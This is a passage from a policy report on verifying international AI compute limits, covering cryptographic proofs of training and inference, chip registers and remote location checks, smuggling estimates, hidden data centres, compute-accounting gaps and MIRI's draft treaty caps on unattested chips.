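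- Reinforcement learning. The prover would also have to prove how the model generated its training data. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where a simple program can score the answers.
- Training across several data centres. Different organisations may control the links between sites, and the verifier would need consistent records from all of them.
- Traffic inside a server. The taps and network cards do not record it.

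Peigné and colleagues think all of these could be added without a new design. They start with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model depends on it. However, mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning are now so common that a working version of the current proposal would cover only a small part of frontier training.

### Is a million-fold overhead too much?

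Sampling could also make compute-intensive proofs practical for inference. In a 2026 online forum discussion, one writer reported that proving a single token from a tiny model took more than a million times as long as generating it, but argued that this might still be acceptable. If a data centre used 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A prover could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before the verifier caught one.

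The writer first estimated that these tokens could carry a few gigabytes of hidden data. The estimate later rose to tens of terabytes because each inference step also produces internal values that later steps reuse, and these values take up far more space than the token.

Another participant replied that the million-fold figure did not account for the context, which is all the earlier text a model uses to generate each token. If the proof must also cover 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead rises 10,000-fold, to 10^10, and the same budget covers only one token in 10^13.

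The 100,000-GPU cluster in the previous section would generate about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens a day. At that scale, the first estimate would allow about 17,000 proofs a day, and the second fewer than two. If 1% of the tokens were false, the verifier would need about 300 proofs for a 95% chance of finding a false one. That would take 25 minutes at the higher rate and nearly six months at the lower one.

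The prover could avoid proving the context again for every token in two ways. It could commit to the stored internal values and prove only the latest step, or it could prove a whole answer at once, as some newer systems do. Xia and colleagues report that one of these newer systems, DeepProve, reaches 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models with 270 million and 124 million parameters. In their own tests of zkLLM, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

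These results suggest that the overhead can be far below a factor of a million. But both systems use whole-number versions of the models, and nobody has measured the overhead for a frontier model in its original arithmetic. The sampling argument is sound in principle, but whether it is practical depends on that overhead.

### Errors in the proof program

A proof enforces only the equations its designers wrote into it, so if they leave one out, a false statement can pass. Xia and colleagues encountered this problem in the version of zkLLM they modified for their tests. The code did not tie the weights' values to the statement it proved, so a proof with altered weights still passed. A similar mistake in a proof of training could lead a verifier to accept a model that the declared run did not produce.

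Xia and colleagues warn that a model can have the declared number of parameters but weights that reduce its computation to that of a much smaller model. A proof of correct inference would still pass, so a verifier that used such proofs to account for a cluster's chip-hours would overestimate how much of its capacity the declared work had used.

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the verifier must trust one public program, eight specialised sets of equations and the underlying proof system. A mistake in translating the prover's training code into the specification would make honest proofs fail, so the prover would have a reason to find and fix it. A missing equation would let false proofs pass, and a prover that noticed it would have no reason to report it. The verifier would need independent experts to search for such errors before relying on the proofs.

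## Finding chips and workloads outside the log

A log covers only the machines that the verifier already knows about, however good its cryptography. The verifier needs a chip count from another source to find out whether a country has undeclared machines.

Scher and Thiergart would count chips mainly by tracking them through the supply chain, because they think secret data centres may be hard to detect.

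### Following a chip from factory to scrap

A chip register would work like a warehouse's stock records. For each owner, the verifier calculates how many chips there should be and compares the result with a physical count:

expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − chips sold − chips scrapped

An owner that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 30,000, sells 8,000 and scraps 2,000 should end it with 120,000. If inspectors find 118,500, the owner has to explain 1,500 missing chips.

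The verifier can't rely on the owner alone for any of these figures. The best place to start checking deliveries is the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay about a proposed US-China agreement, suggests that both countries send auditors to the few factories that make AI chips. These auditors could record the serial number and model of every chip that leaves. For resales, the buyer and seller would each report the serial numbers, so the verifier could spot a sale that only one of them reported. Inspectors would need to see scrapped chips destroyed, because a chip written off on paper may still work.

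Counting finished chips as they leave the factory would miss some of the supply. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a die, the piece of silicon at its core. Huawei stockpiled both before American export controls took effect, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Those parts would not appear in a register of finished chips until someone assembled them and reported it. The factory records also need checking. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the techniques for verifying chip production and finds that none gives enough protection by itself.

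Once chips are installed, inspectors can count them and set up cameras to make sure that none leave the building. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, given access to the data centres. After the first full count, inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the record and ask to see those chips. A few hundred checks would probably reveal widespread false entries, but they would not reveal chips that have no entry.

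### Checking location from a distance

Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to a chip, or to a small processor beside it, and time the signed replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away, but it could be across the border in Malaysia. Each millisecond that the chip or the network takes to handle the message adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. So even under good conditions, the method can often show which region a chip is in but not which building. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage, because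 the check need not reveal the exact site to a rival.

The check depends on the private key the chip uses to sign its replies. If someone extracted that key, a device in another location could send valid replies in the chip's place. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on the results. A chip that stops replying may have been moved, switched off or broken, so the owner would have to produce it for an inspector within an agreed time.

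OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relays a report that American authorities already use a simpler method, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments they consider likely to be diverted. The devices can show where a particular delivery went, but they cover only shipments already under investigation.

### The world's stock and what is missing from the records

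A register started today would have to include the chips that companies have already bought. As of spring 2026, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

| Stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide since 2022 | about 20 million |
| Held by major US-based cloud providers | about 16 million |
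| Rented by Chinese companies from cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Most of this stock should be easy to find, since about 80% of it belongs to a few American companies. But as the third row shows, locating a chip may not reveal who is using it. A rented chip may be in a registered American data centre, but the register doesn't list the customer. The range in that row is so wide because cloud providers do not publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. Tracing those customers requires the providers' records or a log of the workloads.

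A register that covered only the best-known AI developers would also leave out most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

#### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of chip smuggling. Indictments and investigative reporting describe diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing capacity.

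The low end of that range is close to the amount already documented. The high end is much less certain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undiscovered. Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Quartz describes one smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 64,000 H100s. This is a tenth of the median estimate, so if the median is right, most of the smuggling took other routes or escaped the trade data.

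NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. A senior Commerce Department official has contradicted him. The indictments make Huang's position hard to accept, though they don't show how many chips have been diverted in total.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the government of the country they end up in. Many of those in China may be running openly in commercial data centres, and China could declare them if it joined an agreement. The American government would then have to judge whether the declaration was complete, but it would have no reliable sales records to compare it with.

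#### Chips made in China

China's own chip production creates a different gap, because those chips don't appear in foreign manufacturers' customer records. Chinese companies also obtained parts abroad. IFP reports that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, in some cases in violation of American rules. This is not a count of working chips, because each chip also needs memory and some designs combine several dies.

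According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, export controls on manufacturing equipment limit China's chip production by making large volumes more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers therefore prefer Western chips when they can get them. One forecaster nevertheless expects Huawei chips made in China to supply about a quarter of the computing capacity the country acquires in 2026. Foreign auditors could count future output if China let them into its factories, but they would have to reconstruct past output from company records.

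There is no authoritative public total to check any of this against. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the American government has a credible secret estimate. Estimates are also hard to compare because "H100-equivalent" has more than one meaning. ChinaTalk compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the calculations here use their speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A chip that does well on 8-bit numbers but poorly on 16-bit numbers will look more capable by ChinaTalk's measure. A register should therefore record the model and quantity of chips, and leave the conversion until later.

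#### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards can also run AI software, and people have bought them in shops that kept no register. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define certain products as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. Excluding gaming cards is reasonable for now, because they have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, which makes them inefficient for training a very large model. But a large number of them could still matter. If one card did a tenth of an H100's work, 50,000 cards would equal 5,000 H100s. The definition would need regular review as gaming cards and distributed training improve.

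### Unexplained hours in declared clusters

A registered data centre can also contain hidden capacity. Compute accounting, the tally of chip-hours described earlier, is meant to reveal it.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. In a year it has 876 million chip-hours. If the declared work and confirmed downtime explain 95% of them, 43.8 million are left over, which is the same as 5,000 chips working all year. At 40% utilisation, these could perform:

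5,000 × 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day × 365 days = 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The unexplained time could therefore contain a training run six times the EU's threshold. If 5% of the time were unexplained on all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, it would equal a million chips running full time, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. Those hours would be spread among many owners, and few could combine them into one run. Even so, accounting errors at known sites could matter as much as hidden sites.

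Idle time is the simplest part to check, because a chip uses much less power when idle than when working. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work a cluster did and comparing the estimate with the declared workloads. The meters would have to be very accurate. On this cluster, the 10% error that Lucid would accept in its testbed equals 10,000 chips, twice the number the verifier is looking for. Averaging many readings would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't correct a meter that always reads low.

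Failures are harder to account for. When a chip fails during a large training run, the developer restarts the run from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. If a run fails every five hours and saves a checkpoint every half hour, each failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 5% of the cluster's time. An honest developer could therefore have a gap as large as the one in the example. The lost work leaves no trace in the finished model, so the verifier would need records made at the time to confirm it, such as hashes of the abandoned steps or captured network traffic.

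Repeated operations cause a similar problem. Developers sometimes calculate the same intermediate values twice to save memory, and inefficient software can take longer than necessary. Rerunning the calculation can confirm its result, but not how many chip-hours the original took.

Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, which would take 3.86 million chip-days. If the cluster could have done the same work at 40%, it needed only 2.89 million. The difference is 960,000 chip-days, enough for another 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier needs its own estimate of the best utilisation that the declared job could reach on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power a job should use. The verifier will accuse developers whose software is merely slow if its estimate is too high, and overlook chip time that could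 have gone to undeclared work if it is too low.

Scher and Thiergart write that, for most ways of classifying what chips do, it is "non-trivial" to argue that the hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. The smaller the permitted gap in the accounting, the more failures and inefficiencies the prover has to document, and some gap will always remain. Inspectors could reduce it by taking custody of broken chips and cutting power to chips the owner says it does not need.

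### Looking for hidden data centres

Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much power. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 32,000 chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 45 megawatts. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would draw about 920 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid records, new substations and transmission lines could reveal demand on that scale.

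Nearly all this electricity becomes heat, which the site has to release. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared sensors can detect some of the heat. But other industries also use a great deal of power and cooling, so inspectors can only use an unusual reading to decide where to look. Small sites are even harder to spot, because a group of 5,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their main methods.

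Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) used public records to map the planned growth of Chinese AI data centres. It found more than 750 exaFLOPS of projected capacity, well above official targets. (An exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second.) It also identified 856 organisations involved in building the data centres, at least 88 of which had documented links to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. The projection is not a count of working chips, because some of the capacity may never be built.

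Procurement contracts give more detail. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, covers Chinese contracts dated between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of military procurement documents spanning three years and concluded that the Chinese military is also acquiring advanced American chips.

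These studies show that restricted chips reach sensitive buyers, but they don't help much in estimating the total number. The 56 chips are less than 0.01% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. C4ADS notes that the chips often appear within large orders for many products, where regulators have trouble spotting them. A state that wanted to keep a project secret could also stop publishing the contracts.

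#### People who know about the project

A hidden data centre needs people to build and run it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose learning from these people through confidential whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. All three could expose violations at declared sites as well as hidden ones, and they need much less preparation than new chips or network taps.

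It is unclear how well whistleblowing would work. The formula for catching at least one false record also gives the chance that at least one person reports a project. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, that chance is 92%. If each person's chance is only 0.05%, it falls to 22%. The formula holds only if people decide independently, which is unlikely when a state chooses the most loyal staff and punishes their families or colleagues for leaks. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to contact the verifier and protection afterwards, perhaps including a new home abroad.

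Interviews have a similar weakness, since accomplices may lie convincingly. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies between several people's answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and may already do so, but they often cannot show it to third parties without exposing its source. Other states would then have to decide whether to trust the accusation.

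### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed public estimate of how much computing could stay hidden. In its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. Investigators would find the large sites from their size and power use, then trace the remaining chips through manufacturers' customer records.

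The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this range in a comment on *Plan A*, the group's post on further research. It is an 80% confidence interval, so the true share could be above 1.4%. Other accounts of the plan give similar figures. Astral Codex Ten says that investigators could find all but 1.5% of existing chips. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

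A small share of the world's chips can still provide a lot of computing power. The median estimate in the same discussion is 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. That is 7.5% of the 20 million sold by spring 2026. It falls within the group's range only because the scenario assumes the world will have about 200 million by the start of 2029, which brings the share down to about 0.75%. The table shows how quickly the hidden chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP if all of them worked on it together at 40% utilisation.

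| Hidden share | If the world has 20 million | If the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 chips, 145 days | 200,000 chips, 14 days |
| 1.4% | 280,000 chips, 10 days | 2.8 million chips, 1 day |

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement. Smuggling so far gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is 1.5% to 8% of the 20 million total, although, as noted above, smuggled chips are not always hidden. The second assumption leaves out chips that a state set aside earlier, perhaps before anyone had proposed an agreement. An early and complete register would address both problems, but none exists.

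The group argues that a hidden project would still progress too slowly to overtake the monitored ones. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A project with 1.5% of the world's compute has 67 times less than the whole world. If the same relationship holds over that larger gap, the project would progress about 26 times slower. Work that took six months with all the world's compute would take it 13 years, but only about five at the low end of the group's range.

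The result also depends on whether the hidden project is compared with the whole world or with a single developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's computing in 2025, or roughly 8% each on average. A hidden project with 1.5% would have about a fifth or a sixth as much as one of them, and by the same formula it would progress only about four times more slowly. The gap would be smaller still if the developer used much of its computing to serve customers while the hidden project used all of its own for research.

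The calculation also leaves out algorithms, which can leak from monitored projects even when chips cannot. To limit this risk, AI in the scenario advances mainly through more computing instead of better algorithms. But Astral Codex Ten warns that if algorithms keep improving, dangerous models may eventually need only as much hardware as a university laboratory has, which is too little for any chip count to reliably rule out.

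The AI Futures Project says its members disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Its range is best read as a forecast of what a well-run agreement might achieve. Nobody has yet tested it by trying to trace a large stock of existing chips and checking how many the search missed.

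## What a cap on unattested compute would require

Some chips will go unlogged because nobody finds them, and others because the parties agree to exempt them. How well a cap limits the work these chips could do together depends on what the cap counts.

### Four quantities to limit

The EU AI Act and similar laws count the FLOP in a single training run. This measure is closest to the model itself, but it does not limit the number of smaller runs. In a year, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete about 1,260 runs of 10^22 FLOP each, which a developer could use to search for better algorithms. The rule also has to define when several periods of training count as one run, because a developer can resume training a finished model. Finally, a FLOP limit requires a trusted way to measure FLOP, which chips outside the log lack, so a cap on those chips has to count the chips themselves.

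Inspectors can easily count the chips at a site they know about. However, 2,000 sites with 16 chips each would hold 32,000 chips, as many as the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier would use. A per-site limit works only if small sites can't train one model together (the next section covers how far they can) or if the rule treats cooperating sites as one.

A limit per owner would cover all of a company's sites, but it would miss owners who pooled their chips. It would also miss renters, who may own no chips. By the estimate in the previous section, Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The limit would have to apply to whoever controls the chips, including through subsidiaries and rental contracts.

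A limit on the unattested share of a country's chips would cover every site and owner at once. But the parties would need a reliable national total to calculate that share, and the number of unattested chips allowed would grow with the total. A 1% limit would allow 200,000 unattested chips if the country had 20 million chips, and 2 million if it had 200 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument against monitoring only newly made chips, which is that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small part of the world's stock.

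### The largest hidden run

The multiplication used earlier to size a declared run also gives the largest run that a number of unattested chips could complete:

largest hidden run = unattested chips × FLOP per chip per day × utilisation × days

For 16 H100s working at 40% utilisation for a year, this gives:

16 × 8.64 × 10^19 × 0.4 × 365 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

| Unattested H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
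|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Within a year, 16 chips could not reach any of these thresholds, 1,000 could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, and 100,000 could pass all three.

These figures assume that all the chips work on one model without interruption. Chips scattered across many sites would probably achieve less. But training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would make each chip 2.5 times as fast, so the assumptions can matter as much as the size of the cap.

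Negotiators could also start with the largest run they are willing to leave undetected and work backwards:

cap = largest tolerable run ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × utilisation × days)

A country could leave at most about 7,900 H100s unattested if it had to keep a year-long hidden run below 10^26 FLOP. The limit falls to 790 for 10^25 FLOP and 79 for 10^24. Major US-based cloud providers hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, so even the loosest of these caps would require them to attest 99.95% of their capacity.

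The cap would have to cover undeclared chips, exempt chips, chips too old to attest, and the unexplained hours in declared clusters. Those hours alone would exceed the cap for a limit of 10^26 FLOP if two clusters like the one in the previous section each had a gap equal to 5,000 chips. Unless accounting became much more precise, a country with many chips would have to either accept that a larger hidden run was possible or rely on rules that prevent separate owners from combining their capacity.

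### MIRI's draft agreement

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies on rules of this kind. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it. The draft has four main limits.

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
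| 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed this |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of a finished model may exceed this |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training runs above this need approval and monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared facilities open to inspection |

The ban applies to training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's extra duties begin. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They kept the same FLOP thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

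The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that predate the agreement as well as new ones. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft applies the limit to each post-training run, so a final text would need to specify whether successive runs count together.

Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer would report its code, its training data and the expected FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

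Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

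To deal with splitting, the draft defines a cluster broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. The draft also bars states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips between sites to stay below the limit. These rules make splitting illegal, but the verifier still has to detect that the sites are cooperating.

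#### Why 16 chips

Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit should not affect ordinary computer users. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size, training in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation, could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the slower speed in the table above, 10^24 would take five years.

The cap protects less well against prohibited modification of existing models. On the faster assumption, 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. An undeclared cluster of permitted size could therefore modify an existing model beyond that limit well within a year.

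A lower limit on cluster size would reduce this problem but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They suggest 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later limit.

An appendix gives a staged schedule for registering clusters, starting with the largest.

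| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Days needed for 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 11,691 | Never |

Except for the largest clusters, each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could complete a prohibited run. The order is sensible, but the schedule allows the smallest clusters much longer than the 120 days in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach could also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

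### The Compute Pause Button and Plan A

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed size. It does not commit to a particular threshold, but it mentions examples from other regulatory proposals, which call for closer scrutiny at 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 H100s. These two figures could not serve together as a cap on hidden computing, because a cluster of that size could pass the training threshold in three days, based on the table above.

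Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly contribute a way of combining controls. Some would be built into chips, such as a fixed FLOP limit or a licence that expires. Others would track chips, components and customers, and a third group would restrict production and exports. They expect the system to collapse if any of the three groups is missing. For example, a chip with a built-in limit is little use if other factories can sell chips without one. They acknowledge that some of these controls, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

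Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies more on bringing nearly all chips under control. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would move the chips they trace to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion and an increase of perhaps 0.1–1% in the cost of each new data centre.

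The 1.5% figure is a forecast of the share of chips that investigators would probably miss, not a permitted share. A state that wanted a stricter guarantee would have to find more chips or show that those it had not found could not work together.

### Enforcing the cap

A law could require anyone with more than a set number of chips to declare them all, with penalties for omissions. This would probably reach most commercial owners, because officials could check the declarations against chip makers' and distributors' sales records. It would do much less against a government hiding its own chips. For that case, the MIRI draft lets other states request inspections of suspected sites, and the inspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's council calling for an inspection. But both members of the council, the United States and China, would have to agree to each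 inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

#### Checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could identify their customers before renting chips to them, as banks do before opening accounts. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose applying these "know your customer" checks to chip buyers too, and then confirming where the chips went.

The check has to cover a customer's use across all providers. A customer who rented 3,200 H100s from each of ten companies for 90 days would use almost 10^26 FLOP in total but just under 10^25 at each company, so no single provider would see a run above the EU's threshold. A regulator that received all ten records could add them together if the customer used the same identity at each company or the regulator knew who controlled each account.

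#### Renewable licences

The offline licences described earlier could also limit how much computation someone could do with chips moved out of a monitored building. If 1,000 H100s disappeared just after a 30-day renewal, they could perform about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP before their licences expired, enough to reach the MIRI limit. With a seven-day licence, the figure would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A licence could also allow a fixed number of FLOP instead of a period of time, if the chip had a reliable meter.

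Short licences leave less time for misuse but make the owner more dependent on the authority. A fault or dispute that delayed a renewal could stop lawful services. For parties worried about withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest the option of requiring several states to approve each renewal, so that a state leaving the agreement would lose the use of its licensed chips.

Licensing would work best on new chips with the lock built in. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could fit older chips with secure controls in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. A software update alone would not be enough, because owners could decline to install it and states could probably break the security of current chips.

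#### Limits on cluster formation

Chips can also have restrictions on which other chips they exchange data with, or how quickly. In a "fixed set", a chip works at full speed only with a particular group, so buying more chips doesn't automatically give the owner a larger training cluster. An H100's fast links carry 7,200 gigabits a second, 288 times the 25 gigabits a second in MIRI's definition of a cluster.

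The gap makes the restriction useful against methods that need constant communication between chips, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. The MIRI draft would also let the technical body limit the chips' speed, their access to memory and the number formats they can use. Each limit could slow some lawful work, so the parties would need to test it on real services first.

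#### Removing untracked hardware

Owners of unregistered chips may be more willing to declare them if they get something in return. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy such chips or store them in monitored facilities where the owners can still use them remotely. Subsidised electricity could also encourage owners to come forward. Buying 200,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock, would cost roughly $6.2 billion at about $31,000 each. Governments could buy broken chips for less and destroy them so that they can't be repaired and add to the hidden total.

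Offering to buy chips will not uncover those whose owners want to keep them secret. Domestic police could investigate smugglers, monitor repair shops and pose as buyers or sellers. A state would have difficulty doing this on another state's territory.

### What exemptions would cost

#### Scientific research

The MIRI draft would let the technical body approve particular uses, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP, but they would not count as unattested compute because inspectors would monitor them. Somebody would still have to decide whether a medical model was limited to medicine or had broader abilities.

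A blanket exemption for scientific computing, like the one in Shavit's design, would allow far more unattested compute, since 10,000 exempt H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The draft avoids this because it defines clusters by their capacity, so a weather laboratory whose chips could train AI would also have to accept monitoring.

#### Small firms

Ten thousand firms with 16 H100s each would have 160,000 unattested chips. Each firm could perform at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, but together they could perform 2 × 10^27. The draft sets no numerical cap on this total. It relies on the ban on networking small clusters and on states making "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales.

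Raising the exemption to 100 chips would spare more firms from inspections, but it would also let each of them pass 10^24 FLOP in less than a year, even at the slower speed used here.

#### Personal devices

Inspecting every phone and gaming computer would be impractical and a severe invasion of privacy. Exempting them weakens the cap only slightly now but could weaken it more later, as with the gaming cards discussed in the previous section.

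According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments following Plan A could introduce cap-and-trade if production of consumer hardware heads towards about twice its current level, issuing a limited number of permits that companies can buy and sell. They could also require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and exempt the redesigned chips from the cap. The concern is that, in a much larger market, one buyer might collect the equivalent of 5–10% of all 2026 consumer hardware unnoticed.

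#### Military and intelligence agencies

An exemption for the armed forces would be the most damaging, because a rival state would be among the actors most likely to run a hidden project. Exempting 100,000 military chips would allow the 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier.

The MIRI draft covers these agencies too, but it would allow sensitive sites to use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might consider this unfair. This arrangement would also rely more on the attestation and metering methods described earlier as weakest against a state that owns the building.

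### How better algorithms loosen the cap

A fixed number of chips becomes less restrictive each year as algorithms improve. Researchers describe the combined effect of computation and algorithms as "effective compute":

effective compute = actual FLOP × improvement in algorithms since the starting date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the same ability would need 27 times less computation after three years, or 216 times less if the yearly rate were sixfold. To keep hidden models equally limited, a verifier would have to divide the cap by the same factor.

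| Years since the agreement | Improvement at 3× a year | Equivalent of a 16-chip cap | Improvement at 6× a year | Equivalent of a 16-chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.3 chips | 6 | 2.7 chips |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 chips | 36 | 0.4 chips |
| 3 | 27 | 0.6 chips | 216 | 0.07 chips |

At either rate, the cap would fall below a single H100 within three years. If it stayed at 16 chips and efficiency tripled each year, a year of hidden training after three years would be equivalent to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the starting efficiency. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would be equivalent to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold.

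#### The dispute over the rate

The threefold estimate comes from past improvements in language models. The estimate cited near the start, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, is about 2.5 times a year, or 16 times over three years. The two estimates are close enough for planning, but both describe a period when researchers could publish freely and had growing amounts of compute for experiments.

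It makes sense to prepare for faster algorithmic progress, because progress is uneven and one new idea can be worth years of ordinary improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues worry that a similar advance in fine-tuning or inference could arrive with little warning. AI systems that can do research might also speed up the search for better algorithms.

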